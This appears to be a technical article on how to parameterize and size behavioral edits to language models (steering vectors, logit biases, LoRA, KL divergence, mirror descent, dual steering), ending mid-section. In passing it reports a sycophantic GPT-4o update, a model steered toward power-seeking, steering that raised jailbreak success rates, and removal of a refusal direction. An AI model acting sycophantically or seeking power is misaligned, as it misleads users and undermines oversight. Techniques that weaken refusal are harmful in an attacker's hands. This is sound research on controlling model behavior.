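# Which parameterization to use for behavioral interventions on AI models

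## Where an intervention acts and how its size is measured

A behavioral intervention on an AI model is a change made to a trained model to make some pattern of behavior more or less likely. The pattern might be sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy), power-seeking, refusal of harmful requests, or the reading level of its answers. Developers can make such a change at several places inside a language model. Almost any change also affects behaviors they didn't mean to alter, so they usually try to keep it small. Which of two edits is smaller can depend on what they measure and which variables they use to measure it.

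### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model splits a prompt such as "He is my" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The numbers in it are activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights, which are the matrices the layers use in their computations, stay the same across prompts.

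After the last layer comes one more multiplication. Write $\lambda$ for the final activation at the last token, here "my", and $\gamma_y$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$, a vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, $z_y = \lambda \cdot \gamma_y$. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

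Suppose the vocabulary held only "father", "friend" and "mother", with logits 6.2, 6.2 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

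### Three sites

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, sorts control methods by whether they act on the prompt, weights, activations or decoding of outputs. Rewriting a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. The other categories give three sites for an edit: weights, activations and logits.

**Activations.** Researchers usually edit activations by adding a steering vector. To build one for sycophancy, they run the model on paired examples, one sycophantic and one not, average the activations at some layer over each group, and subtract one average from the other. As the model runs, code replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Miehling and colleagues give an example with Llama-2-7b-chat, at layer 15 with a multiplier of −10. A user introduces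 herself as a language researcher with a strong view and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. Steering changes the model's response from "Agree" to one that disclaims any opinion and describes the question as unsettled.

A steering vector acts only while the code that adds it is running. By default it affects every prompt, but the developer can limit it to certain token positions or set a condition for when it applies. Position may matter a lot. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that, on 300 held-out questions about sycophancy, one vector applied across the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic extremes. Another vector, applied while the model wrote its answer, closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. The two vectors also differed in direction and layer, so position alone may not explain the difference.

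Access is the main practical limit. The intervention requires changing numbers in the middle of the computation. The model's developer can do this, but outsiders can do it only with open-weight models (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*).

**Logits.** An edit here adds a score to some tokens' logits after the last layer and just before softmax, once for each generated token. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) compute such scores from word counts in labeled text. At each step, their method selects the tokens most typical of the desired style from the model's most likely candidates and adds the same constant to each selected token's logit. They tested it on reading level, politeness and toxicity, of which toxicity is the clearest safety concern.

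The method of An and colleagues needs the full set of logits at every step, so Si and colleagues class logit editing as a technique for open-weight models. Customers of some closed models can use a cruder version. OpenAI, for example, lets users of supported models set a bias between −100 and 100 for any token. The company's own example also shows a weakness of intervening on logits. A bias of −100 on "time", with and without a leading space, makes those two tokens very unlikely, but the model can still write "Time" or build the word from smaller tokens. Logit edits act on tokens, and a behavior such as sycophancy has no fixed list of tokens to edit.

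**Weights.** Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA change has 65,536. Both kinds of change are in place before any prompt arrives and last until someone restores the old weights or removes the added matrices.

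A weight edit applies to every input, but its effect varies. It shifts the edited layer's output by $\Delta W h$, which depends on the incoming activation $h$, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same $\alpha v$ for every prompt. Some weight edits and activation edits are still exactly equivalent. Editing weights requires access to them or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. The second option is becoming less available. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it in May 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

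### Measuring the size of an edit

The most familiar measure is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Most steering work uses it implicitly, by adding a multiple of a direction to the untransformed coordinates and judging the size of the change by its length.

Length describes the numbers inside the model, and an edit can be long without having any effect. Adding 5 to all three logits in the example above is a change of length $5\sqrt{3} \approx 8.7$, and it alters no probability at all. The alternative is to measure how far the output distribution moves. The standard tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

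$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Consider a model that either agrees with a user's mistaken claim or corrects it. Before an edit it does each half the time; afterwards it agrees 10% of the time. Averaging over the original model's outputs gives forward KL, KL(original || edited):

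$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Averaging over the edited model's outputs gives reverse KL, KL(edited || original):

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The gap between the two numbers widens as the edit gets stronger. If the chance of agreeing falls toward zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at $\ln 2$, about 0.69. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains the general pattern. Forward KL becomes very large when an edit makes a likely output unlikely, and reverse KL becomes very large when it makes an unlikely output likely. If the goal is to eliminate a common behavior, forward KL will therefore be very large when the edit succeeds, unless the measurement excludes that behavior.

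### Site, coordinates and measure

Descriptions of interventions often conflate three choices. The site is where the edit happens. The coordinates are the variables used to express the edit, and they determine what counts as moving in a straight line. The site and coordinates together are the edit's parameterization. The measure, which assigns the edit a size, is a separate choice.

Even when the site and both endpoints stay fixed, the choice of coordinates changes the path between the endpoints. In the three-token example, adding 2 to the logit of "father" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Going halfway in logits, by adding 1, gives 0.73, while going halfway in probabilities gives 0.69. The final activation and the logits are natural coordinates, while the probabilities, or the average unembedding vector under them, are mean coordinates. A straight path in one system is generally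 curved in the other.

Two edits at the same site, written in the same coordinates, illustrate the role of the measure. Edit A adds 2 to the logit of "father", and edit B adds 3 to the logit of "mother".

| | Edit A: "father" +2 | Edit B: "mother" +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of that token, before and after | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.001 → 0.020 |
| Euclidean length, in logits | 2 | 3 |
| Euclidean length, in probabilities | 0.54 | 0.023 |
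| Forward KL (nats) | 0.434 | 0.016 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.328 | 0.041 |

B is the larger edit when measured by length in logits. A is about 27 times larger when measured by forward KL, because it moves probability between outcomes that were both common. A is also larger under reverse KL, but only by a factor of about 8, because B raises the probability of something the original model almost never produced. None of these figures is the true size, because the importance of an edit also depends on what the outputs are. If "mother" stood for a rare but dangerous output, a developer might care about B far more than any of the KL figures would suggest.

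Euclidean length at the activations also depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Rotation preserves lengths, but stretching does not. If we double one entry of every final activation and halve the matching entry of every unembedding vector, the inner products, logits and probabilities stay the same, but an edit along that entry becomes twice as long. The KL divergence between the outputs does not change, which is much of its appeal as a measure. It is also one of the Bregman divergences, the family on which the optimization method called mirror descent is based.

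Researchers already edit activations and measure the size of the edit by its effect on outputs. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, searches over layers and strengths and discards any setting whose average KL divergence on a set of ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses more than one measure on the same edit. On harmful prompts, it uses only the part of forward KL that comes from words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". On prompts that elicit the behavior being steered, it compares full output distributions to check that a repaired vector still does what the original vector did.

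A KL figure therefore means little without its direction, the tokens it covers and the prompts it averages over. A setting that passes the 0.1 filter on ordinary instructions could still change the model's outputs a great deal on an attempted jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

### Locality, reversibility and robustness

Intervention sites may differ little in how well they produce the target behavior. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a weight edit, a LoRA edit and a steering vector to make Gemma-2-9B-IT more power-seeking, as a test of control. On a scale from 0 to 4, the unedited model scored 1.87. With their proposed training objective, the three edits scored 3.59, 3.56 and 3.62. If different edits can reach nearly the same score, the choice between them has to depend on other properties, of which three matter most.

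Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves other outputs, prompts and behaviors unchanged. Li and Kasneci steered models with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), none of which targets the refusal of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of jailbreak attacks rose from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the worst case rose from 4.7% to 51.2%. Testing that model only for power-seeking would not have detected this increase. Siu and colleagues steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and found the largest side effects, a degradation of up to 76%, in a group of social behaviors that includes sycophancy.

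An edit is reversible if whoever made it can restore the earlier behavior. Reversibility matters because some failures show up only after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, including by validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it could begin rolling the update back three days later.

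An edit is robust if it keeps its intended effect under new inputs, stronger settings or later training. A single name like "sycophancy" can cover behaviors that a model represents differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares steering vectors for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. On a Gemma model, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. On a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59% but factual sycophancy by only 11%. A developer who tested that vector only on opinion questions would have overestimated how much sycophancy it controlled.

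## How mirror descent changes which edits count as small

Finding the smallest edit with a given effect is an optimization problem. Mirror descent is a method for such problems that uses an explicit measure of size, which one can replace with another. *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (Petit-Talamon, Lambert and Korba, 2025) traces the method to a 1983 book by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, and the family of measures it uses to a 1967 paper by Lev Bregman.

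### Three tokens and one target

Suppose a model's vocabulary holds only "father", "mother" and "friend", and its final activation has two entries. The unembedding vectors are (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". After the prompt "He is my", the final activation is about (−0.896, 0.203). Its inner products with the unembedding vectors give logits of 0.896, −0.896 and 0.203, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

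A developer wants "mother" to be as likely as "father". The two tokens have equal logits exactly when the first entry of the activation is zero, so every activation of the form (0, *b*) meets the goal. The second entry can take any value, and it determines how likely "friend" becomes. Any change to "friend" is off-target, and how much it changes depends on which measure of edit size the developer minimizes. The arithmetic would be the same if the three outputs were complying with a harmful request, refusing it and asking a clarifying question.

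### Gradient descent as gain minus squared length

Let the score to raise be the logit of "mother" minus the logit of "father". It equals twice the first entry of the activation, so its gradient is $g = (2, 0)$ everywhere. Starting from $\lambda_0$, a gradient step moves to the activation $\lambda$ that maximizes

$$g \cdot (\lambda - \lambda_0) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|\lambda - \lambda_0\|^2 .$$

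The first term estimates how much the score rises, the second penalizes the squared length of the step, and the step size $\eta$ sets their relative weight. (Textbooks usually minimize a loss instead of maximizing a score, which flips a sign and is why the method is called "descent".) At the maximum the derivative is zero, so $\lambda = \lambda_0 + \eta g$, the familiar rule of adding a multiple of the gradient. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that writing the update as a maximization is useful because it separates the direction of improvement from which movements count as small.

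With $\eta = 0.448$ the step ends at (0, 0.203), where the probabilities are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. The probability of "friend" has risen by more than a quarter, although its logit hasn't moved. This happens because softmax exponentiates the logits. The term for "father" falls from 2.45 to 1, while the term for "mother" rises only from 0.41 to 1. The total therefore shrinks, and the unchanged term for "friend" becomes a larger share of it.

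### Replacing the squared length

Mirror descent keeps the linear gain and replaces half the squared length with a Bregman divergence. To build one, pick a strictly convex, differentiable function $\psi$, called the potential, and draw its tangent at the starting point $z$. The divergence is the gap between the function and that tangent at the new point $x$:

$$D_\psi(x, z) = \psi(x) - \psi(z) - \nabla\psi(z)\cdot(x - z).$$

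The Bregman divergence is zero when $x = z$ and positive otherwise. It is generally not symmetric, because the gap between the function and its tangent depends on whether the tangent is drawn at $z$ or at $x$.

The step now maximizes $g \cdot (x - z) - \frac{1}{\eta} D_\psi(x, z)$. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $x$ is $\nabla\psi(x) - \nabla\psi(z)$, so at the maximum

$$\nabla\psi(x) = \nabla\psi(z) + \eta g .$$

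The mirror step maps the starting point through $\nabla\psi$ into a second set of coordinates, adds the gradient there, and maps the result back.

Two potentials are standard. The first is half the squared norm, $\psi(x) = \frac12\|x\|^2$. Its gradient is $x$, so the two sets of coordinates are the same, and the mirror step is ordinary gradient descent.

The other standard potential is negative entropy, $\psi(p) = \sum_y p_y \log p_y$, which applies to probabilities. Its gradient is $\log p_y$ plus a constant, so the mirror map takes probabilities to logits, and softmax takes them back. Its Bregman divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$, which for an edit is reverse KL. The mirror step multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta g_y}$ and renormalizes. This exponential tilt is the same as adding $\eta g_y$ to each logit. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*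 (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives softmax from the same potential and other decoding rules from other potentials. Tsallis entropies and log barriers give other kinds of step.

In the example, let the score be the probability of "mother" minus that of "father". Its gradient is −1 for "father", 1 for "mother" and 0 for "friend". With squared length as the potential, the step moves 0.25 of probability from "father" to "mother", which leaves both at 0.35 and "friend" at 0.30. With negative entropy, the step divides the probability of "father" by 2.45, multiplies that of "mother" by 2.45, and renormalizes, which gives 0.31 for both and 0.38 for "friend". A larger Euclidean step can make a probability negative (a step of 0.7 would put "father" at −0.1), while the entropy step always returns valid probabilities.

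### The potential built into softmax

For an edit to the final activation, softmax supplies a potential of its own. This is the log-normalizer, the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of softmax:

$$A(\lambda) = \log \sum_y e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma_y}.$$

The gradient of the softmax's log-normalizer is the average unembedding vector, so it maps the final activation to mean coordinates. Park and colleagues note that the log-normalizer's Bregman divergence of the edited activation from the original is exactly forward KL. A mirror step with this potential therefore adds the score's gradient to the mean coordinates and raises the score as much as possible per unit of forward KL.

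In the example, the average unembedding vector starts at 0.6(−1, 0) + 0.1(1, 0) + 0.3(0, 1) = (−0.5, 0.3). Adding a quarter of $g$ gives (0, 0.3). The second entry is the probability of "friend", which has to stay at 0.3. The first entry is zero, so the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two tokens.

| | Euclidean step on the activation | Step in mean coordinates |
|---|---|---|
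| "father", "mother", "friend" | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Final activation | (0, 0.203) | (0, −0.154) |
| Euclidean length of the edit | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.236 | 0.250 |

The Euclidean step is smaller by length and by reverse KL, and the step in mean coordinates is smaller by forward KL. Although the edits differ in size by only 6% to 8% on these measures, their off-target effects differ much more, since one raises "friend" by 8 percentage points and the other leaves it unchanged.

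The Euclidean step here also happens to have the lowest reverse KL of any edit that makes the two tokens equally likely, because of the chosen coordinates. Adding to the first entry of the activation raises one logit, lowers another by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, which is the exponential tilt from the entropy case.

### Two meanings of "primal" and "dual"

In mirror descent, "primal" usually refers to the variables an author starts from and "dual" to the coordinates in which the step adds the gradient, so the labels swap when an author starts from the other set. Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013), in *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent*, start from the natural parameters of a distribution and call its means dual. Park and colleagues do the same for language models. Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, work on reinforcement learning and start from the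 probabilities of actions, so their dual coordinates are logits.

| | "Primal" | "Dual" |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | final activation | average unembedding vector |
| Raskutti and Mukherjee | natural parameters | mean parameters |
| Peng and colleagues | probabilities | logits |

The conflicting uses of "dual" affect what an implementer computes when told to "add the score in the dual space". In Park and colleagues' usage, this is a step in mean coordinates and leaves "friend" at 0.30. In Peng and colleagues' usage, it raises "friend" to 0.38. The terms *natural coordinates* and *mean coordinates* avoid the ambiguity because they don't depend on which coordinates one starts from.

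Raskutti and Mukherjee also give the rule that connects the two versions. Each potential has a conjugate whose gradient inverts the potential's gradient, and replacing a potential with its conjugate swaps the two arguments of the Bregman divergence. The log-normalizer and negative entropy are conjugates, which is why one yields forward KL and the other reverse KL.

### Very small steps

For a small change $\delta$, a smooth Bregman divergence is close to $\frac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the potential at the starting point. With this approximation the best step is

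$$\delta = \eta H^{-1} g .$$

When $H$ is the Fisher information matrix, the method is natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari popularized in 1998. For the log-normalizer, $H$ is this matrix. It equals the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current token probabilities, and defines the Fisher metric on final activations. A direction is long under this metric if moving along it changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another.

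In the example,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.21 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $H^{-1}g$ points along (0.21, −0.15). For every unit it adds to the first entry, the natural gradient subtracts about 0.71 from the second. A single step long enough to equalize "father" and "mother" overshoots: the probabilities come out at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. If the developer instead takes ten shorter steps and recomputes $H$ each time, "friend" ends at 0.293. In the limit of very small steps it ends at 0.30, where the mirror step arrives in one move.

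Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro explain the discrepancy in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020). Both methods approximate the same continuous path. Natural gradient descent holds the gradient and the metric fixed during each step, while mirror descent holds only the gradient fixed and lets the metric change. In the three-token example the gradient is constant, so the mirror step makes no error. Raskutti and Mukherjee prove that a mirror step in one coordinate system is exactly a natural-gradient step in the other, so a natural-gradient step in mean coordinates would reach 0.30 immediately.

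The distinction matters because behavioral edits are rarely tiny. An edit that follows the Fisher metric in one large step can differ from the edit with the smallest forward KL, even though the two agree for small changes. Mirror descent avoids this error but needs maps in both directions between the coordinate systems. The map from a final activation to the average unembedding vector is easy to compute, but with a realistic vocabulary the map back has no simple formula. Mirror descent also requires a metric that comes from a potential, and not every metric does. Gunasekar and colleagues give $H(w) = I + ww^\top$ as a counterexample. Such a metric has no Bregman divergence and no second set of coordinates, although one can still follow it numerically.

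### Rewriting the model without changing it

We now replace the second entry of every activation with the sum of both entries, so the starting activation (−0.896, 0.203) becomes (−0.896, −0.693). To keep every logit the same, we change the unembedding vector of "friend" from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) and leave the other two unchanged. The model gives the same probabilities as before at every activation.

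The shortest edit that sets the first entry to zero now ends at (0, −0.693), where the probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The same procedure raised "friend" from 0.30 to 0.38 in the original coordinates but lowers it to 0.20 in the rewritten ones. The new edit also has a larger KL divergence than the old one in both directions, at 0.226 nats forward and 0.311 reverse. The edit with the smallest forward KL still gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the one with the smallest reverse KL still gives 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38.

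Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to confusing displacements with probes. A displacement is a difference between activations, and a probe is a linear function that maps an activation to a number. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but a change of coordinates affects them differently. If a matrix $M$ transforms the activations, a displacement $v$ becomes $Mv$ and a probe $w$ becomes $M^{-\top}w$. In the example, the probe for the score is (2, 0) before and after the rewrite, while the displacement changes from (0.896, 0) to (0.896, 0.896), so the two are no longer parallel.

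Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements stays consistent under every invertible change of coordinates, so one has to choose an inner product first. Adding a probe to an activation implicitly uses the ordinary inner product in whatever coordinates the model has. Mean coordinates avoid the problem because they are averages of unembedding vectors, which transform in the same way as probes.

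Many steering vectors avoid this problem. A vector made by subtracting average activations is already a displacement, so adding a fixed multiple of it has the same effect in any linear coordinates. Its length still depends on the coordinates, and so does whether it is shorter than another edit. Yao and colleagues discuss a safety-relevant example from Arditi and colleagues, who studied refusal by adding a mean-difference vector to activations at its full length and, separately, removing the activations' component along the same direction. Both interventions affected refusal, and Arditi and colleagues reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length matters only when it is added, while removing a component requires a definition of perpendicular, so the two experiments can both be sound without testing the same geometric claim.

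### The argument from arbitrary coordinates

The example suggests a general argument against Euclidean length:

1. The size of an edit should be a fact about the model, and shouldn't depend on how someone wrote down its numbers.
2. One can rewrite final activations and unembedding vectors in other coordinates without changing any output probability.
3. Euclidean length picks out different edits as the smallest in different coordinates of this kind.
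4. KL divergence between output distributions picks out the same edit in all of them.

Euclidean length alone therefore doesn't measure the size of an edit to the model, but KL divergence at least could.

The third and fourth premises are arithmetic. For the second, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the output probabilities stay the same when we multiply the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, multiply the activations by its inverse transpose, and shift all the unembedding vectors by any constant vector. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that no other transformation preserves these probabilities, so they determine the activations only up to an invertible linear map.

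That freedom comes from softmax, and a particular architecture may allow less. Most transformers normalize the residual stream just before the unembedding step and then multiply each entry by a learned scale. Doubling one entry of the final activation only requires a different scale. Adding one entry to another, as in the example, would require an extra matrix that standard models don't have at that point, so no setting of the original model's weights would produce the rewritten model, even though it computes the same function. Attention heads can allow complete freedom. A head's queries and keys matter only through their inner products. As Yao and colleagues observe, one can therefore multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, reduce this freedom but don't remove it.

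The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give a reason to take it seriously. They trained a network, rewrote its weights as a length multiplied by a direction, and recomputed a standard score for choosing between models. The score changed from −212.7 to −227.1, although the network was the same. A developer comparing two networks by that score could prefer one only because of how its weights were stored.

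### Whether trained networks have preferred coordinates

One could reply that the coordinates of a trained network aren't arbitrary, because training took place in them and may have shaped the network in ways that depend on them.

Zhao shows by example that training in different coordinates can produce different solutions to the same problem. Suppose we use gradient descent to find non-negative numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$. Started from zero and run in very small steps, it ends at (0.2, 0.4), the solution with the shortest Euclidean length. If we instead write each $x$ as the square of another number $y$ and run the same method on $y$ from a small starting value, it ends close to (0, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum. In terms of $x$, the second run is mirror descent with negative entropy.

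In language models, Euclidean geometry sometimes matches meaning reasonably well, even though the training objective doesn't determine the Euclidean inner product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the most relevant argument for why. Using a simplified mathematical model, it shows that the implicit bias of gradient descent can make the representations of independent concepts almost perpendicular in the Euclidean sense. If real models inherit this property, adding a direction for one concept would have little effect on the others. That would be a reason to measure an edit's size by Euclidean length in the trained coordinates rather than in rewritten ones. The paper leaves open how closely a given model matches this result.

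A second body of evidence concerns individual entries of the residual stream, none of which should be special in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some are special in practice and tentatively attributed this to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight separately. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes why Adam is a plausible cause. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates back, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. According to *S2D* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, rotating the coordinates in which Adam works makes the outlying entries disappear with no loss of performance.

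*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outlying entries first appear after the first normalization operation, and attributes them to that operation's learned scales. This may not contradict the earlier finding, which concerned the residual stream rather than the output of a normalization layer. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes architectural changes that shrink activations considerably while keeping Adam and standard normalization, so Adam alone doesn't make large outliers inevitable.

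Even if the cause were clear, special entries would do little to support Euclidean length, because rotating the coordinates changes which entries stand out but leaves every length the same. If anything, they count against it, since Euclidean length treats a change of 1 the same in an entry that usually stays near 0.1 as in one that usually reaches 100. The argument about nearly perpendicular concepts supports Euclidean length better because it bears directly on the inner product. None of these findings comes from a test of edits to a safety-relevant behavior.

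### Several measures pass the test

Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that any metric gives consistent answers if one transforms it along with the coordinates, so invariance does not rule out other metrics. In the rewritten example, one could measure a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ by $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + (\delta_2 - \delta_1)^2}$, which is the original Euclidean length in new notation. The smallest edit then raises "friend" to 0.38 again. The advantage of the Fisher metric is that standard software automatically transforms it correctly. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that its invariance "should not be the decisive factor" in choosing it.

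Another candidate is the causal inner product, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses to compare concepts across languages. It rescales the space by the covariance of the unembedding vectors, so that independent concepts tend to be perpendicular. The corresponding length for activations uses almost the same matrix as the Fisher metric, but weights every token in the vocabulary equally instead of by its current probability. This length doesn't depend on the choice of linear coordinates or on the prompt. But it gives thousands of tokens that the model would never produce in a given context as much weight as the likely ones.

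Any comparison that uses only the two output distributions also passes automatically. One example is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities.

| Measure that the edit minimizes | "friend", original coordinates | "friend", rewritten coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the activation change | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Length based on the causal inner product | 0.38 | 0.38 |
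| Reverse KL | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Forward KL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Measures of this kind can also miss differences in internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between their outputs but very different internal representations. This doesn't matter for an edit to the final activation, because only the unembedding step uses that activation. It can matter for edits at earlier layers, where other computations also use the activations.

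The developer has to choose among invariant measures based on what they want to preserve. Suppose an edit must make "father" and "mother" equally likely and can reach any distribution over the tokens. Minimizing forward KL splits the pair's combined probability evenly and leaves every other token's probability unchanged. Minimizing reverse KL gives both tokens the geometric mean of their old probabilities and renormalizes, which always shifts some of their probability to other tokens. The more unequal their starting probabilities, the more the pair loses. If "father" starts at 0.699, "mother" at 0.001 and "friend" at 0.3, minimizing forward KL leaves "friend" at 0.30, while minimizing reverse KL raises it to 0.85.

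## Adding a concept direction to the final activation

Developers who want to change a concept in a model's output often train a probe for it and then add the probe's weights to an activation. At the final activation, only the unembedding step and softmax lie between the edit and the output probabilities, so it is possible to calculate exactly which edit changes the output least. Park and colleagues found that, among edits that reach a given probe score, the one with the smallest forward KL adds the probe's weights to the mean coordinates instead of to the activation. They call this method dual steering.

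### Probes and displacements

Let $W$ be a concept with two values, such as male (0) and female (1). A linear probe for it is a list of weights $\beta$ that satisfies

$$P(W=1 \mid \lambda) = \sigma(\beta\cdot\lambda + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $b$ is an offset. Logistic regression fits weights of this form. The standard method, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, replaces $\lambda_0$ with $\lambda_0 + t\beta$. The score $\beta\cdot\lambda$ rises in proportion to $t$, so the predicted probability of the concept approaches 1.

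Any displacement $v$ with $\beta\cdot v > 0$ raises the score, and many raise it just as much as $\beta$ does, so the probe gives no reason to prefer $v = \beta$. Park and colleagues call the standard method a type mismatch, because a probe is a function of activations, not a change in one. Similarly, a price list is a function that takes a basket of groceries and returns a cost. If apples cost \$2 each and rice costs \$3 a kilogram, adding the price list to the basket would add two apples and three kilograms of rice. If the shop lists the same rice at \$0.30 per 100 grams, the same rule adds only 30 grams of rice.

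*FishBack* (2026) converts a probe $\beta$ to a displacement $v$ using $v \propto M^{-1}\beta$, where the matrix $M$ is the chosen metric. Adding the probe itself to the activation is equivalent to setting $M$ to the identity matrix.

A difference of mean activations, for example between contexts like "She is the" and "He is the", is already a displacement and needs no conversion. Researchers still often use probe weights and displacements interchangeably. Yao and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who add both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compare their directions by cosine similarity. The comparison makes sense if Euclidean angles are meaningful, but adding unconverted probe weights also requires Euclidean lengths to be meaningful. Yao and colleagues add that the metric can also matter during training, because many probes are trained with a penalty on the squared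 length of their weights, which makes the fitted probe depend on the coordinates.

### The smallest edit for a given probe score

Park and colleagues avoid choosing a metric on activations. They fix the score the edit must reach, $\beta\cdot\lambda = c$, and look for the activation with the smallest forward KL. Write $\phi(\lambda)$ for the average unembedding vector and $\phi_0$ for its value before the edit. With $A$ the log-normalizer,

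$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\lambda_0} \,\|\, P_\lambda) = A(\lambda) - A(\lambda_0) - \phi_0\cdot(\lambda - \lambda_0).$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of $A$ is $\phi$, so the gradient of the divergence is $\phi(\lambda) - \phi_0$.
2. The moves that keep the score at $c$ are the displacements $v$ with $\beta\cdot v = 0$. At the minimum $\hat\lambda$, none of them can reduce the divergence, so $(\phi(\hat\lambda) - \phi_0)\cdot v = 0$ for every such $v$.
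3. Only multiples of $\beta$ have this property. Therefore $\phi(\hat\lambda) = \phi_0 + t\beta$ for some number $t$.

The mean coordinates have moved in a straight line along the probe. The types now agree, and the proof does not use the lengths of activations or the angles between them.

This part of the theorem holds for any list of weights $\beta$, including those of a poor probe. It guarantees that the total change in the output is small, but doesn't identify which tokens gain or lose probability, which a developer also wants to know.

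### Which tokens should change

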